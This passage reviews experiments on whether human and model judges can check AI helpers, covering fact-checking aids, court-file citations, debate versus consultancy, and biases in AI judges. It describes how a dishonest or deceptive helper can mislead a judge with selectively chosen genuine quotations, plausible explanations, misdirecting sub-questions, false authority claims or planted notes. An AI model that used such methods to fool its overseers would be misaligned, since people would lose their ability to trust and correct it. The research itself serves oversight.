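The checking judge rejects 60% of the false claims but also 10% of the true ones. Checking therefore raises accuracy only while the helper is right less than about 86% of the time. So as helpers improve, a developer who selects judges for accuracy will end up with judges who don't check. Those judges would be right only half the time if the helper later began to argue for wrong answers half the time. Even so, accuracy was the most common measure in the 22 studies of AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Sixteen used it, while 13 measured over-reliance.

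A gap between the two rates can appear even if the judge doesn't check the helper's claims. The judge may notice when the helper sounds unsure, or may already have known some of the answers. A comparison with unaided judges would reveal this prior knowledge.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of help let people check facts. Paid raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

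The table covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the assistant was right | Raters' accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone | Better than with no help | Not reliably worse |
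| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse than with no help |
| The same, plus the assistant's confidence | 84% | Worse than with no help |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

A verdict with reasons helped most when it was right but made raters less accurate when it was wrong, so it did not improve their accuracy overall. Only quotations without a verdict reliably raised overall accuracy.

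If we count every mistaken rating as agreement with the opposite verdict, these figures give a rough measure of discrimination. Without help, raters agreed with the assistant on about 71% of the sentences it got right and 39% of those it got wrong. With quotations, they agreed on 79% and 36%, so the gap grew from about 33 to 43 percentage points. Raters never saw the assistant's verdict, so they can't have been deferring to it. But they did rely on the assistant to choose the quotations, and a deceptive helper could have chosen genuine quotations that supported the wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues also note that the assistant's evidence may often have been sound even when its verdict was wrong.

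When raters from the same pool returned with more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them with the hard sentences, and seeing the assistant's full output made them less accurate than they were with no help.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for similar benefits on questions about science, general facts, long documents and deception. People saw the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

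Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. It was milder than the fact-checkers' over-reliance, because people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong. However, they failed to use the help to catch the model's errors. A second answer should have made that easier, but people tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

Another condition shows how a helper can misdirect a judge without stating anything false. The model broke each question into smaller ones and gave people those it was least sure about. This improved their answers to some factual questions, but not to questions about whether an AI was behaving deceptively. If the suspicious conversation was about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving deceptively.

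### Quotations from the court file

When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, a US court can rule for the creditor without a trial, which is called a default judgment. Court staff are supposed to check first that the creditor's paperwork meets the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, they have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor and found that in 4% it should not have done so at all.

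They then built an assistant that states whether a case meets each requirement and cites the passages that support its answer. To prevent invented quotations, the software searches the court file for each passage and discards any it can't find. The researchers trained 66 law students to review cases and randomly gave some of them the assistant. On average across the requirements, students with the assistant were correct 5.3 percentage points more often than the others, and they took about a quarter less time.

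Accuracy is weak evidence of checking here, because a student who accepted everything would have done well. The assistant alone was right on 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement. But the students who had the assistant caught most of its mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone. That advantage could be due to chance, though students who simply accepted its recommendations would have had none. The assisted students did show some over-reliance, because on most requirements they accepted a few errors that unaided students avoided.

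There were too few defective cases to show which kinds of error go unnoticed. In 18 cases, the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these, and students without it caught 11. In 19 others, the evidence for the debtor's address was inadequate. Students with the assistant caught 12 of these, and students without it caught 13.

The unaided students were already right on 78% to 97% of cases, so they understood what they were looking for. The assistant mainly saved them from searching about 55 pages per case. The experiment is good evidence that citations make checking less work for people who know what a passage has to prove. It can't show how the assistant would affect someone who couldn't tell whether the quoted passage met the legal requirement.

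### Giving the helper an opponent

A judge could also get help from two AI systems that argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. They hoped it would favour the truth because lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie. The judge is in much the same position as Goldman's novice choosing between two experts.

The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or a wrong answer to a question about each. Judges then had 90 seconds to look at the story, both arguments and some supporting extracts. The extracts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate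 Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), let each side rebut the other, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

Debate worked better when the judges couldn't see the story and the exchange lasted longer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people, many of them from a university debating team, argue over questions about similar stories. The judges saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates. In a comparison condition, consultancy, a single adviser argued for an answer that was right half the time, and judges chose correctly in 74% of sessions.

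In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing one adviser and 60% with no help. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the change helped the debater with the right answer more. Judges became less accurate when a lone adviser was made more persuasive.

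Consultancy can be used to measure discrimination, the gap between how often judges believe an honest adviser and how often they believe a dishonest one. A judge who accepts everything scores exactly 50%, and each percentage point above that corresponds to two points of discrimination. Judges with a human adviser scored 74%, so their discrimination was about 48 points. Dishonest advisers fooled them 40% of the time, so they must have believed honest ones about 88% of the time. When the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4, the same judges believed it in 74% of sessions when it was right and only 13% when it was wrong, a gap of 61 points. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 was a bad liar; the judges hadn't become better at checking. Researchers who compare judges therefore need to give them the same adviser.

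These judges knew almost nothing about the stories beforehand. People usually know something about a question, and that knowledge can make them look like better checkers than they are. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from one adviser or two debaters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table, calculated from their reported results for 448 one-adviser sessions, shows how often people's own answer matched the one the adviser argued for.

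| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing the adviser | 62% | 39% | 23 points |
| After hearing the adviser | 84% | 63% | 21 points |

The gap in the second row was just as large before the adviser had made its case, so it isn't good evidence that people checked the adviser's claims. The adviser's arguments won over about as many people when it was wrong as when it was right. People weren't agreeing blindly, because those who initially disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 75% of the time when it was right and 51% when it was wrong. But most people who disagreed had been right, and they gave up more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. Debate did better, raising accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%.

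*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with human judges. The topics were obscure scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", and the debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while it went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with one adviser.

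The improvement after debate is statistically reliable but easy to overrate. The judges in that group started below 50%, so they would have improved on average by guessing at random. With only about 90 people in the group, their final score is not clearly better than guessing. Highly confident judges were somewhat more accurate. Among all judges who had seen a debate on the claim they were judging, including some who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident.

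Taken together, the experiments suggest that people discriminate much better when they can see genuine extracts from a source that settles the question.

| Experiment | Who argued | Accuracy with one adviser | Implied discrimination | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 48 points | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 61 points | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Mostly GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 56 points | 88% |
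| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 21 points | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | About zero | 58% |

Other differences between the experiments could explain part of this pattern. The judges in the first three rows had training or experience, while most of the others were ordinary online participants, and the later models may have been more persuasive. Debate also has an advantage regardless of how good the arguments are, because a judge who could simply trust a single adviser can't believe two who contradict each other.

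### When the judge is a model

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive, but debate has helped these judges less consistently. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate. After hearing one adviser, they were right only 54% of the time, which implies a discrimination of 8 points. The models tested by Carro and colleagues could already answer most of the questions, and debate had mixed effects on them. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It fell from 85% to 79% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which could be chance, and from 72% to 48% for Google's small Gemma-3-4B.

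Letting model judges confer did not reliably help either and, as in Tudge's pairs, did not always lead to the better answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, outnumbered judges were more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it. However, the researchers had instructed each judge to hold a particular belief about the topic, so judges may have kept their answers partly because of that instruction.

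Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more directly at whether model judges check claims. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In some conditions, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why before the judge decided. The judge could see the whole problem, so it could test claims in the solution or the critique.

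They scored judges with macro-F1, which grades a judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two grades, so a judge can't score well just by accepting everything. In the worked example, with a helper that is right 95% of the time, the judge that accepts everything gets only 0.49 because it never identifies a wrong answer, while the checking judge gets 0.64.

The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, raising macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. In those pairings, judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones, so they got better at telling the two apart. When judges heard only the proposer defend its solution, they became more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right.

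The researchers also reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see whether they had worked anything out for themselves. In the three successful pairings, judges had done so in at least 88% of their correct verdicts after a full exchange, with or without a critic. In the other two, judges checked less when there was a critic. One judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, checked in 82% of its correct verdicts after hearing only the proposer, but in 31% after also hearing a critic. It summarised what the critic had said as if it were conclusive.

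Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it spots errors better than the judge does and the judge treats its objections as claims to verify. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

A speaker's apparent authority can also sway model judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines authority bias as giving more credibility to statements by authority figures regardless of the evidence, and cites earlier work in which fake references swayed both model and human judges. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for this bias with pairs of answers. In one pair, the plain answer correctly says that nothing in particular happens if a phone charges past 100%, while the other says that "Sokolov et al." documented in 2021 that the phone dies. A similar test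 for confidence bias pairs a plain, correct answer with one that falsely calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measured the effect of labels by swapping them between two responses. When the labels were "expert" and "unknown", the swap changed how often OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the first response by as much as 18 percentage points. With "human" and "unknown", the change was 7 points. The content of the responses stayed the same, so checking it can't explain the difference. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) likewise found that, in scientific, legal and medical tasks, how much an endorsement influences a model depends on the endorser's level of expertise.

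Labels that made a response look recent also affected verdicts, but the judges' written reasons rarely mentioned the labels. This is a problem for any study that relies on such reasons, including the one by Elasky and colleagues, because a judge may write out how it checked a claim and still base its verdict on something else.

A judge can check a claim correctly and then disregard the result. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two model judges assessed whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. Both inspected the new database and confirmed that all 200 rows were there. One had also seen a false note, presented as an expert's preliminary assessment. That judge deferred to the note and failed the agent with a score of 0.70, while the other gave 0.99.

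*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judged answers to questions about images. It used signal detection theory to separate a judge's readiness to say yes from its ability to tell true from false. Adding a plausible explanation, while keeping the image, question and answer the same, shifted the models' judgements about as much on average as deliberate persuasion did. So a helper can mislead a judge without trying to deceive it.

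### Arguments the judge could not follow alone

A scaffolded judge may need help understanding the evidence as well as finding it. Few of these experiments come close to that situation. The fact-checkers could read a quotation, the law students could read a contract, and the judges who couldn't see the science-fiction stories would have understood them. Khan and colleagues describe their model judges as lacking the necessary information but "otherwise as capable" as the debaters, and Michael and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would extend to gaps in reasoning ability.

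The logic puzzles in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues come closer. One judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of them by itself, yet a critic raised the macro-F1 of its verdicts on proposed solutions by 14 points. But finding the rule behind a puzzle is harder than testing a rule that someone else has stated. The judge could test each proposed rule on the puzzle's examples without relying on either helper's word. The result suggests that a judge can supervise work it couldn't have done, provided it can recognise a mistake when someone points it out.

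Someone reading a difficult proof may have no independent way to check an AI's explanation of it. Suppose the seventh step is invalid and the AI misstates the theorem meant to justify it. The reader compares the step with the AI's version of the theorem, finds that they match and accepts the proof. The reader has checked with some care, but has only tested one of the AI's claims against another.

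An experiment could detect this by planting two kinds of error. In some proofs, the step would be wrong but the AI would state the theorem correctly. In others, the AI would misstate the theorem to fit the faulty step. Readers who caught the first kind but missed the second would be checking the step against the AI's statement of the theorem, which they had taken on trust. The experiment would also need a group of readers who got no explanation, to show how many errors people catch without help. It would need sound proofs explained in the same manner, to show whether readers were becoming suspicious of everything.

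An opposing AI could point out the misstated theorem, but the reader would then have to decide which AI had stated it correctly. A textbook would settle that. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that without such a source, the debate may become too complex for the judge to resolve. They hope that judges will then at least report that they are unsure. Their own judges were sometimes overconfident, even about stories that anyone could follow. When they were at least 95% confident after a debate between people, they were right 88% of the time.
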